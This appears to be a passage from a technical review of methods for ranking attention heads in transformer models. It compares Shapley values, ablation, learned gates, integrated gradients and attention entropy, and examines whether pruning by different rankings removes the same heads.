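Ranking the remaining heads again after removing some did more damage on all four tasks, so a head's importance depends on which others are already gone. The Lasso matched re-ranking on swearing with 200 evaluations instead of 5,120, but did worse than simple removal on rhyming. Averaging over random sets can therefore find combinations that one-at-a-time removal misses, but not reliably with so few measurements.

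Interactions between heads may matter more in late layers than in early ones. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits a model with interaction terms to the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on history questions, using three layers at a time. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, explained much more of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three. Pruning that took interactions into account also preserved more accuracy than pruning by a Lasso. If the difference between layers holds generally, Shapley values and removing heads one at a time should disagree most about heads in late layers.

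### Held and Yang's pruning test

Held and Yang (2022) ran the main comparison of Shapley values with another head score. They trained XLM-R base, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated each head's Shapley value from the model's accuracy on 512 questions. They then deleted heads without retraining, starting with the lowest-ranked, and compared four orders: their own Shapley estimate, a plain Monte Carlo estimate from random orders, the gradient score of Michel and colleagues, and random deletion.

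| Held and Yang's estimate compared with | Average advantage over all pruning levels | Advantage with 44% of capacity left |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 5.8 points | 20.9 points |
| Plain Monte Carlo Shapley | 1.6 points | 15.1 points |
| Gradient order | 0.6 points | 12.2 points |

The gradient order won once more than 80% of the heads were gone, but by then neither model did much better than guessing.

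In pruning accuracy, the two Shapley estimates differed more from each other than the better one did from the gradient. By subtraction, the gradient beat plain Monte Carlo by 1 point on average. A gap of 0.6 points is therefore weak evidence about whether Shapley values and gradients measure different things, unless the Shapley estimates are shown to be stable.

Sampling noise is one possible cause, and another is that the two estimates have different targets. Held and Yang cut each order short at half the heads, which brings their estimate closer to single-head ablation. In the three-head example, leaving out the step where a head joins an empty model lowers A and B from 0.5 to 0.25 and puts C first again. A backup head that needs three other heads to be missing would get credit in about 3% of the sampled cases instead of 25%. The cut-off may also explain why their ranking did so well with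 about half the heads left but lost its lead at very high pruning levels, which they never sampled.

Held and Yang found the same set of harmful heads in three separate runs, and the rankings for most of the 15 languages correlated strongly, so the estimates aren't mostly noise. But their method stops sampling a head once its sign is clear, which can leave the order of the helpful heads uncertain. They don't report a correlation between complete rankings from separate runs, which would show how stable that order is.

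The sign also explains the clearest success of Shapley values. Deleting the heads with negative values, four to nine per language, raised accuracy by an average of 1.59 points over the 15 languages. Deleting the same number of heads with the lowest gradient scores raised it by about 0.4 points. The gradient score is an absolute value, so the heads with the lowest scores are inert rather than harmful. Ranking heads by their signed ablation effects might have found many of the same harmful heads with 145 evaluations per language, but Held and Yang didn't test this.

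Their Shapley estimate took about 100 times as much compute as the gradient score. To save compute, they suggest using the gradient to shortlist heads and Shapley values to find the direction of each head's effect. This shortlist would be a poor fit for studying redundancy, because the gradient can be zero for two interchangeable heads, and both would then be left out.

The method came from image networks, where the advantage over a gradient-based score could be much larger. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), removing the top ten neurons for recognising carousels cut accuracy on that class to 20% when the neurons were ranked by Shapley values, and to 64% when they were ranked by neuron conductance, a relative of integrated gradients. This result covers only one image class, and it concerns neurons rather than heads.

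### A Shapley score without task performance

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, uses the term "Shapley value" for something quite different. For each of 500 maths problems, he records which token each head attends to most at every position. The head's score is the entropy $H_i$ of these records plus half the information it shares with each other head in its layer:

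$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} I(i;j)$$

Here $I(i;j)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one head's record reveals about the other's. The formula doesn't depend on whether the model solves the problems. The entropy measures how much a head's pattern varies between examples, unlike the attention entropy defined earlier, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

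The formula also scores redundant heads higher than independent ones. Two heads with identical records and entropy $H$ each score $1.5H$, while an independent head with the same entropy scores $H$. The exact Shapley values for joint entropy would be $0.5H$ for each duplicate. The scores differ because the paper's formula for pairs makes shared information positive, while its general formula for interactions makes it negative.

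The sample is also too small for the measure. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads shares 6.215 units of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500. Any two heads would get this value, whatever they do, if each of the 500 problems produced a different record. The values for GPT-2's first layer, 5.4 to 6.2, are close to the same limit.

When Bouchaffra pruned 20% of GPT-2's heads by this score, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 28.4 to 33.4. Random pruning raised it to about 38. When he pruned 12% or less, random pruning sometimes did better. He did not compare the score with ablation or with Shapley values based on performance.

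## Do learned gates keep the heads that other methods rank highest?

Learned gates mostly keep heads that other methods also rank near the top, but they are a poor way to rank all the heads. Fitting gates is a search for one set of heads that works well, whereas a Shapley value averages over many sets. When several sets work equally well, repeated fits can produce different ones, and any single fit may leave out a head that another method ranks highly.

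### Why a gate fit chooses a set

During a fit, the pressure on each gate depends on the current values of the other gates. With gate values $a$ and $b$, performance is again $a+b-ab$ in the OR circuit, where either head is enough, and $ab$ in the AND circuit, which needs both. Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ for each open gate gives the quantity that the fit tries to maximise, and its slopes are

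$$\text{OR: } \frac{\partial}{\partial a} = 1-b-\lambda, \quad \frac{\partial}{\partial b} = 1-a-\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{AND: } \frac{\partial}{\partial a} = b-\lambda, \quad \frac{\partial}{\partial b} = a-\lambda$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the gates happen to start at $a=0.5$ and $b=0.6$. In the OR circuit, the slopes are 0 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$. Gate $b$ rises, which makes the slope for $a$ negative, and the fit ends with $b$ open and $a$ closed. In the AND circuit, the slopes are 0.2 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$, so $a$ catches up with $b$ and both open.

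A gate fit therefore keeps both heads when the model needs both, but only one when either one is enough. Which one it keeps depends on a small difference at the start of the fit. In the OR circuit, ablation and Shapley values score the two heads equally, but one head gets a gate of 1 and the other a gate of 0.

Changing the penalty produces sets of different sizes, but these sets don't have to fit together into a ranking. Suppose head P does a rough version of a job that heads Q and R do better together:

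| Heads kept | Performance | Minus a penalty of 1 per head | Minus a penalty of 5 per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 5 | **1** |
| Q or R alone | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| P with Q or R | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Q and R | 10 | **8** | 0 |
| All three | 10 | 7 | −5 |

The best choice is to keep Q and R under the small penalty and only P under the large one. No single ranking of the three heads can produce both choices, because P would have to rank first while Q and R took the top two places. Single-head ablation would rank P last, because removing it from the complete model does not worsen its performance.

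### The heads that survive in a translation model

Voita and colleagues made the first comparison between gates and another importance score, using an English–Russian translation model with 48 encoder heads in six layers. They first ranked the heads by layer-wise relevance propagation and looked at what the highest-ranked ones attend to. Some were positional, meaning that at least 90% of the time their largest attention weight fell on the same neighbour, either the previous token or the next. Others were syntactic, meaning that they picked out relations such as a verb and its object more accurately than a rule that always chooses the most common distance between the two words. One head in the first layer attended mainly to the rarest words in the sentence.

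They then fitted gates while continuing to train the encoder. They froze the decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, so that it couldn't compensate for deleted encoder heads. On a standard translation dataset, the model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with ten of the 48 heads. On film and television subtitles, it lost only 0.25 BLEU with four heads left.

The learned gates removed the positional and syntactic heads last. Relevance propagation had also ranked heads with these roles highly, so Voita and colleagues concluded that the two methods support each other.

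This agreement is about roles, and the paper gives no rank correlation for individual heads. One piece of evidence is that the subtitle model still had every role with 17 heads left. But if three heads share a role, a random choice of 17 of the 48 heads would keep at least one of them 74% of the time, and if only one head has the role, it would be kept 35% of the time. The more heavily pruned models are better evidence, because most of their remaining heads have a recognisable role.

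Retraining makes it hard to tell whether the heads that survive pruning are the same ones that relevance propagation ranked highly. Voita and colleagues saw positional heads begin to track syntax as the gates removed other heads. A syntactic head in the pruned model may therefore have had a different role, and a different relevance score, in the original.

The gates also select heads from the whole encoder, whereas the relevance scores only compare heads within a layer. When four heads remain across six layers, at least two layers have none, and the relevance scores don't indicate which layers those should be.

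### Other heads fixed or free to adapt

Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about roles. They disabled heads in BERT and found that, on most tasks, the most important head in each layer tended not to have an interpretable attention pattern. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, suggest that both findings can be right because the experiments define importance differently. Kovaleva and colleagues measured a head's importance with every other head fixed, while Voita and colleagues measured it when the other heads could adapt to its absence.

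Wen and colleagues consider the second definition more practical. Transformers aren't trained to keep working when a particular head fails, and several heads may carry out one function jointly, so it makes sense to let the remaining heads adjust. After enough adjustment, however, the remaining heads no longer correspond one-to-one to the original heads, so the result describes the pruned model and may not apply to the model the researcher wanted to understand.

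This explanation is a conjecture that the paper doesn't test. Its experiments are on small transformers trained on nested brackets, which reach similar accuracy with very different attention patterns. The two earlier studies also differ in model, task and how they judge whether a head is interpretable, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. A direct test would prune the same model once with retraining and once without, then compare which heads remain.

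### Gates on a frozen model

Causal head gating allows less adaptation because Nam and colleagues freeze the model's weights, which prevents heads from learning new roles. The gates still adjust to one another, so each gate measures whether its head is useful alongside the other retained heads.

They checked the scores by switching heads on and off in order of score. Switching off the heads that scored highest for facilitation made the correct text less likely, switching off interfering heads made it more likely, and switching off irrelevant heads changed little. The other gates stayed at their fitted values, so the test confirms that the scores predict effects in the gated model, but not that they match the effects of ablating single heads in the intact model.

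Nam and colleagues' comparison with activation patching comes closer to answering that. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and two groups of tasks. Each prompt in the first group gave ten worked examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. They corrupted the prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, then copied in head outputs from the clean prompts to see which heads restored the right answer. They counted a head as identified if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. The second group used abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB, and there they used a statistical test to decide which heads counted.

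In both groups, the heads that patching identified had higher facilitation scores than the rest, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance ($t=8.52$ for the word tasks and $t=11.18$ for the patterns). The degrees of freedom imply that the smaller set in each comparison had at most 24 heads for the word tasks and 54 for the patterns.

But each head's gate score in this test is its maximum over several fits, ten for each word task and 20 for each pattern task. Nam and colleagues chose the maximum because a head may belong to one sufficient set and not to another. In the OR circuit, the maximum would correctly be high for both heads after enough fits. Taking the maximum also makes a high score easy to get. When they fitted the same model ten times on syntax questions, 73% of its heads reached a facilitation score of 0.5 at least once.

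The $t$ statistics also compare averages, so they don't measure how many of the top 20 heads by gate are in the top 20 by patching. Nam and colleagues think that patching misses many relevant heads but rarely picks a wrong one, while gating finds more of the relevant heads but also picks more wrong ones. If so, the heads identified by patching should have high gate scores, but many heads with high gate scores won't be identified by patching.

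### How much the fits disagree with each other

Nam and colleagues repeated the fits with ten random seeds on four Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. Over all tasks, 84% of heads had a facilitation or interference score of at least 0.5 in one or more fits. Far fewer reached it every time:

| Task | Heads that facilitate in all ten fits | Heads that facilitate in at least one fit |
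|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3.0–4.5% in three models, 18.7% in Llama-3.1-8B | 57–75% |
| Maths | 18–38% | 74–81% |

A typical syntax fit gives about 26% of heads a facilitation score of at least 0.5. If every fit chose the same heads, both columns in the syntax row would show 26%. If each fit chose heads independently at random, about 95% of heads would be chosen at least once and practically none would be chosen every time. The actual fits agree more than they would by chance, but a single fit is a bad guide to which heads the next one will keep.

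A head can also facilitate in one fit and interfere in another. On syntax, 51% to 59% of heads interfere in at least one fit. This share and the share that facilitate at least once add up to more than 100% in every model, so at least 19% to 29% of heads received both labels. Whether such a head helps or hurts depends on which other heads the fit kept.

This variation lowers the noise ceiling for any comparison with a single gate fit, and more data wouldn't necessarily raise it. If a model contains several sets of heads that can each do the task, different fits will keep different sets however many prompts they use. Averaging the gates over many fits would give these interchangeable heads intermediate scores, closer to their Shapley values. Taking the maximum, as Nam and colleagues did, gives them full scores, and taking the minimum would give them scores near zero.

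Maths has the most consistent heads, perhaps because it needs more of the network. More than half of all heads facilitate it in a typical fit, which leaves fewer heads to form alternative sets.

Nam and colleagues also report correlations averaging 0.992 between the scores of different models. The models have different numbers of heads, from 512 to 1,024, so their heads can't be matched one-to-one, and the correlations must compare how the scores are distributed. These correlations don't contradict the variation across seeds, because two models or two fits can have the same share of facilitating heads even if the heads themselves differ.

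### Learning an order directly

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, change the training so that it produces a ranking. Each component $h$ of the model, which can be an attention head, a feed-forward block or the input, has a score $s_h$. At every training step they draw a random budget $k$ and set the component's mask to

$$\alpha_h = \sigma(s_h + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_h \alpha_h = k$$

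where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A mask below 1 mixes the component's output with its output on a second prompt, as a partial version of activation patching. The scores then move in the direction that best preserves the model's answer. Because the same scores have to work for every budget, the top ten components are always among the top twenty. In the example with P, Q and R, this method would have to compromise, since no order is best for both budgets.

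Such conflicts seem to be uncommon in practice. Arora and colleagues also trained two ordinary kinds of mask at several penalties and measured what share of each smaller set was also in the larger ones. The share averaged 97% for one kind and 90% for the other, which uses the same kind of random gate as Voita and colleagues. With the random gates, the lowest share for any model and task was 80%, on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are high enough to make a ranking from repeated runs reasonable, although some overlap is expected by chance, since a random set of half the components would include about half of any smaller set.

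The nesting is compatible with the variation that Nam and colleagues found, because it appears across runs with different penalties, while they compared runs with different seeds. If all the runs for a task start from similar scores, they may keep the same ones out of a group of interchangeable heads. The tasks are also narrower, with pairs of closely matched prompts, so there may be fewer alternative sets of heads.

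### Why the first step matches integrated gradients

Arora and colleagues prove that their method starts out as a gradient method. All scores are zero at first, so with $N$ components and a budget of $k$, every mask has the same value $t = k/N$. Let $g_h(t)$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the mask of component $h$ at that point, and $\bar g(t)$ the average slope over all components. The gradient for the component's score is

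$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_h} = t(1-t)\,\big[g_h(t) - \bar g(t)\big]$$

The factor $t(1-t)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. The average appears because the budget is fixed, so opening one mask further means closing the others slightly. Averaging over all budgets amounts to averaging over $t$ from 0 to 1:

$$\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,\big[g_h(t)-\bar g(t)\big]\,dt = \frac16\Big(\mathrm{IG}_h - \frac1N\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j\Big), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_h = \int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,g_h(t)\,dt$$

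The result holds up to an error that shrinks as $1/N$. $\mathrm{IG}_h$ is a version of integrated gradients in which all components fade together, as in EAP-IG, with the most weight on the middle of the path. Centring subtracts the same number from every component, so it doesn't affect the order. After one average step of plain gradient descent, the learned ranking therefore matches the ranking by these integrated gradients.

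The proof depends on the optimiser. Arora and colleagues mostly used Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each update. With their usual settings, the first step depends on how often a component's slope exceeds the average along the path, but not on the size of the difference.

Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the masks are no longer equal. In the OR circuit, for example, both heads receive a weighted average of 0.5 on the first step, the same as in the AND circuit. Once one head's mask is slightly larger, the other head becomes less useful and the gap can grow. Training can therefore separate interchangeable heads that integrated gradients would rank equally.

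### Where the rankings agree and where they don't

Arora and colleagues compared the rankings from several methods on 12 combinations of model and task, using four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Activation patching, AttnLRP, ordinary masks and a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path all produced rankings similar to those from their own method. These four methods were also among the better ones at choosing components that preserve the model's behaviour.

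The weaker gradient methods clearly disagreed with the learned ranking about feed-forward blocks, but not about attention heads. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, the main outlier was attribution patching, again because of its scores for feed-forward blocks. Disagreement about a few blocks can greatly lower a correlation that includes both kinds of component. GPT-2 small has 12 feed-forward blocks and 144 heads. If one method ranked all 12 blocks first and another ranked them last, the Spearman correlation would be only 0.57, even if both ordered the heads identically.

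On subtraction, addition and a task about months, L15H13 and L16H21 have some of the highest learned scores in Llama-3.1-8B. The same two heads stood out in separate experiments on maths problems by Bair and colleagues.

L9H6, a name mover in GPT-2 small, is an exception to the general agreement between methods. The learned ranking and AttnLRP give it a high score, and ordinary masks keep it, but integrated gradients and activation patching rank it among the lowest components. This resembles the gap that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found between the head's restoration and removal ranks.

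A likely reason is that L9H6 helps when much of the network is running on corrupted values but interferes when everything else is intact. Mask training mostly takes place in partly corrupted networks, where the head is useful. This can't be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients are also computed on partly corrupted networks and still rank the head low. However, integrated gradients corrupt every component by the same amount, while a mask can keep the head's inputs intact and corrupt competing components.

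Methods can also agree with each other while contradicting the published account of a circuit. They consistently rank L11H2 very low, although it is one of the backup name movers in the same circuit. Because learned masks remove many heads at once, they could in principle reveal backups that single-head scores miss, but a backup adds little when the mask already keeps the main name movers.

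## Do attention entropy and confidence identify the heads that matter when removed?

Attention entropy and confidence can suggest which heads to test, but they don't reliably identify the heads that matter when removed. The intuition behind both scores is that a head that puts most of its attention on one token has probably learned to detect something specific, while a head that spreads its attention widely only averages information from many tokens. The evidence is mostly indirect, because few studies compare either score with the effect of removing each head.

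### Confidence and relevance in a translation model

Voita and colleagues expected confident heads to be important for translation. They compared each head's confidence with its relevance score in their English–Russian subtitle model and found that the two agreed "to a reasonable extent". They judged this from maps of the 48 heads and did not report a correlation coefficient. Much of the agreement comes from the positional heads, which attend to a neighbouring token. In every language pair they tested, each of these heads' largest attention weight averaged above 0.8, and most also ranked high on relevance.

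The one clear exception was the rare-words head, which was the most relevant head in the first layer but had low confidence. In sentences with at least one token outside the 500 most common, its largest attention weight fell on the rarest token 66% of the time, and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time.

A head can be selective in this way without being confident. Suppose it always gives the rarest of 20 tokens a weight of 0.2 and each of the others about 0.04. Its confidence is only 0.2, even though the rarest token always gets nearly five times the weight of any other. Confidence does not measure whether the largest weight consistently falls on the same kind of token. Keeping only the confident heads would have discarded the most relevant head in the layer.

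The comparison also doesn't test removal. Relevance scores describe the intact model, so their agreement with confidence doesn't establish that removing confident heads does the most damage.

### What the attention pattern leaves out

Two heads can have the same attention entropy and confidence but write very different amounts to the residual stream. Suppose two heads read the same two tokens, whose value vectors have lengths 0 and 1 in both heads. One head gives 95% of its attention to the first token, and the other gives 95% to the second. Both have a confidence of 0.95 and an entropy of 0.20, but their outputs have lengths of 0.05 and 0.95.

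Language models contain many heads like the first one. They put most of their attention on an attention sink, a token with little meaning that is often the first in the text. The sink's value vector is often close to zero, so the head outputs almost nothing.

For this reason, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat low entropy as a possible sign that a head is inactive, the opposite of the usual intuition. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, they compared 12 scores on 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen models. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

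Low entropy was not the best of the 12 scores for any of the 14 models. For eight of them, the best score was the average length of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. Using attention to the first token, the researchers could zero an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best other score for each model, they could zero 12.2%. Choosing the best score after seeing the results inflates the second figure, but the gap was large in all four OLMo-2 models, where they could zero at most 2.1% of heads using attention to the first token and 8.3% to 20.6% using the best other score.

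Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose not to test very broad attention as a sign of inactivity because it is common in early layers, which tend to be important. Ranking all of a model's heads from lowest to highest entropy could therefore put many important early heads near the bottom.

Even the length of a head's output vector doesn't show whether later layers use it. A long vector can have little effect on the answer, and only an intervention or a gradient would reveal this.

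### Heads that can work with a fixed pattern

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) report correlations for most of the heads in a language model, but they froze the heads' attention patterns instead of removing the heads. They wanted to make training more efficient by finding heads whose attention weights could stay the same for every input. Halfway through training a 124-million-parameter model with 144 heads, they replaced the attention weights of one head at a time with a fixed pattern fitted to that head's average, and measured how much the loss rose. The results cover 118 heads because the fit was too poor for the other 26.

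Their main score was attention variance, which measures how much a head's pattern changes from one input to another. It had a Spearman correlation of 0.723 with the cost of fixing the pattern, and −0.798 with entropy. The link with entropy is partly mathematical. If $a$ is the list of attention weights from one position and $\bar a$ is its average over inputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar a\|^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\|a\|^2 - \|\bar a\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j a_j\big]$$

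The right-hand side is the head's confidence at that position. A head with low confidence must therefore have low variance, because attention that is spread nearly evenly cannot change much between inputs. A confident head can have high variance if it attends to different positions on different inputs, or low variance if it always attends to the same one.

Because variance and entropy are closely related, variance might predict how much removing a head reduces performance only by separating heads with concentrated attention from those with diffuse attention. Li and colleagues tested this with a partial correlation between the variance and removal rankings, controlling first for layer, then for both layer and entropy.

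| Controlled for | Correlation between variance and cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.723 |
| Layer | 0.733 |
| Layer and entropy | 0.543 |

Controlling for layer barely changes the correlation, so a shared layer trend doesn't explain it. The last row shows that how much a head's pattern changes gives information that entropy doesn't. If two heads are in the same layer and have the same entropy, holding the pattern fixed still tends to hurt the model more for the head whose pattern changes more.

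The table also allows a rough estimate of how well entropy predicts the drop in performance when a head is fixed. If variance and entropy are as closely related within layers as they are overall, the correlation between entropy and this drop is about −0.6. Fixing concentrated heads would then tend to hurt performance more, as the intuition suggests, but entropy would add almost nothing to the prediction once the variance is known.

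However, a head with a fixed pattern still takes a weighted average of the current input's values, so it continues to move information between positions. Removing the head stops this. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token has zero variance, so fixing its pattern does no harm, but removing the head could do serious damage because the model would lose the information about the previous token.

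Li and colleagues also compared deleting heads with fixing their attention patterns. When they fixed the patterns of the half of the heads with the lowest variance and continued training, perplexity was 2.5% higher than in an ordinary model. Deleting the same heads raised it by 3.0%. In a separate comparison, pruning by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues gave lower perplexity than pruning by low variance. Li and colleagues conclude that low variance identifies heads whose attention can be fixed, but does not generally rank heads for removal.

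A score that also used the head's output predicted the damage from fixing its attention pattern better than variance did. This score measures how much the fix changes the direction of the residual stream, and its correlation with the damage was 0.810. The correlation for the size of the head's output alone was 0.654. Output size may be less useful here than in the zeroing experiments because a head with a large output can keep most of it when only its pattern is fixed.

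### Two heads with the same entropy

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, compared entropy with ablation in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They studied the heads that combine a table's columns, three in each of 18 layers. In one test, the model had to predict $y = a \cdot b + c$ from examples.

Heads 0 and 2 in the first layer both had a normalised entropy of 0.22. A head with only four positions to attend to would score roughly this if it gave 94% of its attention to one of them. Ablating head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating any head in another layer, leaving aside those also numbered 2. Ablating head 0 had almost no effect. On a second dataset with 50 columns, the two heads had entropies of 0.22 and 0.24, and again only head 2 had a large effect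 in that layer.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention is necessary but not sufficient for a head to matter. Their results support only the claim that it is not sufficient. In the layers they report, head 1 never has an entropy below 0.61, but on the 50-column dataset, ablating head 1 in the last layer had an effect of 0.035 standard deviations. This is larger than the effect of ablating head 0 in any layer, including the first, where head 0 is highly concentrated.

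Two synthetic datasets and 54 heads are too few to show how often entropy fails. But the matched pair shows that two heads in the same layer can have equally concentrated attention and very different effects when removed, so a difference between layers can't explain the different effects.

### Heads that attend to known gene pairs

An attention score could also measure what a head attends to. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested such a score on Geneformer, a transformer with 324 heads that reads a cell's active genes as if they were words. He ranked the heads by how well their attention distinguished gene pairs with a known regulatory link from other pairs. He then zeroed heads and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes change when researchers suppress a given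 gene. The intact model scored 0.704, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Heads zeroed | Drop for the top-ranked heads | Drop for random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Zeroing the top-ranked heads caused no statistically significant drop in the score, while zeroing 10 or 20 random heads did. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that seem to track regulation matter less than random ones. But zeroing 50 random heads had no significant effect, so the result depends heavily on which random heads were drawn. Three other random sets lowered the score by 0.0004 to 0.0028, and only the largest of these drops was significant.

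His measure of success is a bigger problem. The score comes from attention weights, apparently those in layer 13, since they give the same 0.704 in the intact model. Removing a head from a later layer can't change those weights, which would explain why zeroing all 18 heads in layer 14 didn't change the score at all. The match with known regulation is generally better in later layers and peaks in layer 15, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect the score. A random set, by contrast, would take about 70% of its heads from layers before 13.

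However, when Kendiukhov made the attention of selected heads uniform, the model's output changed 23 times as much for top-ranked heads as for the same number of random ones. The top-ranked heads may have more influence simply because they are closer to the output. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence that they do nothing for the model, though it does show that good attention scores need not predict damage on a chosen measure.

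In one of his controls, zeroing a set of heads labelled as entropy-matched lowered the score by 0.0042, a highly significant drop. Zeroing the top five regulatory heads had no significant effect. If the two sets had similar entropies, then entropy did not distinguish the heads that affected the score from those that didn't. Differences in layer could again explain the different effects.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) reports a more favourable result. It scores heads by how confidently their attention represents a causal structure, then prunes them starting from either end of the ranking. It concludes that heads that encode this structure are important for generating legal moves in a game. This "structural confidence" differs from the average largest attention weight.

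### When attention is a usable first screen

Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention patterns to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. This works best when the researcher knows what pattern to expect, such as attention to the previous token or from a verb to its object. A head with that pattern is a sensible candidate for ablation, and a false candidate requires only one more test. It would also help to rank heads within each layer, which avoids comparing early layers with late ones, and to check the length of their outputs, which exposes many attention sinks.

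Attention is a much riskier basis for deciding which heads to ignore or delete, because an important head with diffuse attention would never be tested by ablation. Testing a random sample of the rejected heads only partly solves this. Suppose a researcher shortlists 10% of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, ablates a random 50 of the others and finds that none matters. At 95% confidence, up to 6% of the rejected heads, or about 270, could still be important.

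## Do different rankings lead to the same pruned heads?

Different rankings usually don't lead to the same pruned heads. Two methods can remove mostly different heads from the same model, and if they remove only a few, the pruned models may still perform about equally well. The choice of heads matters more as more are removed, but retraining the pruned model can recover much of the performance lost to a poor choice.

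### Why the order is unreliable at the bottom

Pruning removes the lowest-scoring heads, whose importance scores tend to be small and close together. The intact translation model that Michel and colleagues studied scores 36.05 BLEU, and removing any one of 73 of its 96 encoder heads changes that by 0.1 or less. To two decimals, those 73 changes can take only 21 different values, so many heads tie. A small error or a different test set can move a head across the cut-off. Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the largest effects on one dataset tended to have the same effect on another, but pruning depends on the order of the heads with smaller effects.

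Two methods can remove mostly different heads and still produce models with similar accuracy. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 heads do nothing useful, and two methods each remove 20 of those 60 at random. The two sets will share about seven heads, for a Jaccard index of 0.2, but both pruned models will perform equally well. Accuracy can also differ when the sets are nearly identical. If two methods agree on 19 of the 20 heads they remove, but one method's remaining head is essential, the Jaccard index is 0.90, yet only one of the pruned models still works.

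### Early pruning curves

The first comparisons of rankings for pruning plotted performance against the number of heads removed. Michel and colleagues removed 10% of the heads at a time, ordered either by gradient score or by how much performance fell when they removed each head alone. With the gradient order, they could remove up to 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT without a noticeable loss. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply.

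The gradient order gave better results than the measured order, even though the measurements came from the same test data as the curves. One possible reason is that the gradient score averages absolute values, so it can be high for a head whose good and bad effects cancel out in the measured score. Removing many such heads at once would change many of the model's outputs.

The gradient order may also have benefited from scores that were updated during pruning. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, say that Michel and colleagues' method recomputes the scores each time it removes a group of heads. But Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, list it among the methods that compute them only once. If Li and colleagues are right, the curves compare updated gradient scores with measurements made before any heads were removed.

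Hao and colleagues compared three ways of ranking BERT's heads for pruning, using 200 examples from each of four classification tasks to score the heads. Their attention attribution did about as well as the gradient score, and both did much better than ranking heads by the accuracy lost when each is removed alone. On MNLI, BERT kept about 60% accuracy with a tenth of its heads when they used attribution, and about 40% when they used the gradient. Guessing among MNLI's three possible answers would give about 33%. The accuracy-based ranking may have done worse partly because 200 examples produce many ties.

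Neither paper reports how many of the removed heads the methods had in common, so the curves are evidence about performance only.

### Attention sinks, weights and activations

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, compared the heads their method removes with those removed by magnitude pruning and Wanda. Their method removes the heads that give the most attention to the first token, on the assumption that these attention sinks do little. Magnitude pruning removes the heads with the smallest weights, and Wanda scores heads by multiplying the size of their weights by the size of the activations those weights receive.

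| Model | Heads removed | Sink and magnitude | Sink and Wanda | Wanda and magnitude | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.344 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.113 | 0.453 | 0.191 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.104 | 0.431 | 0.130 | 0.075 |

The values are Jaccard indices. The column for Wanda and magnitude comes from a second comparison in the same paper, where some of the other values differ slightly.

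The paper gives no chance level, but its figures are enough to estimate one. The three values for Gemma-3-4B are exactly 4/32, 7/32 and 11/32. The model has 34 layers of eight heads, and Sok and colleagues never prune the first or last layer. Each method therefore seems to remove one head from each of the other 32 layers, and the index seems to be the share of those layers in which two methods pick the same head. Random picks would match in one layer out of eight on average. The chance levels for the other two models assume the same procedure.

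The sink and magnitude scores agree no better than chance in Gemma-3-4B, and slightly worse than chance in Llama-3.1-8B. The sink score and Wanda agree much better in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, where about 60% of the heads they remove are the same. In Gemma-3-4B, they match in seven layers, but random picks would match in at least seven about 10% of the time. If every method removes the same number of heads from each layer, this overlap can't be explained by the methods removing more heads from the same layers.

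The pruned models also perform differently, and the best method depends on the test. On eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the intact Llama-3.1-8B averages 67.3%. Pruning a quarter of its heads lowers the average to 63.1% with the sink score, 57.2% with Wanda and 40.3% with magnitude. But the model pruned with Wanda predicts Wikipedia text better, with a perplexity of 10.8 against 20.6 with the sink score.

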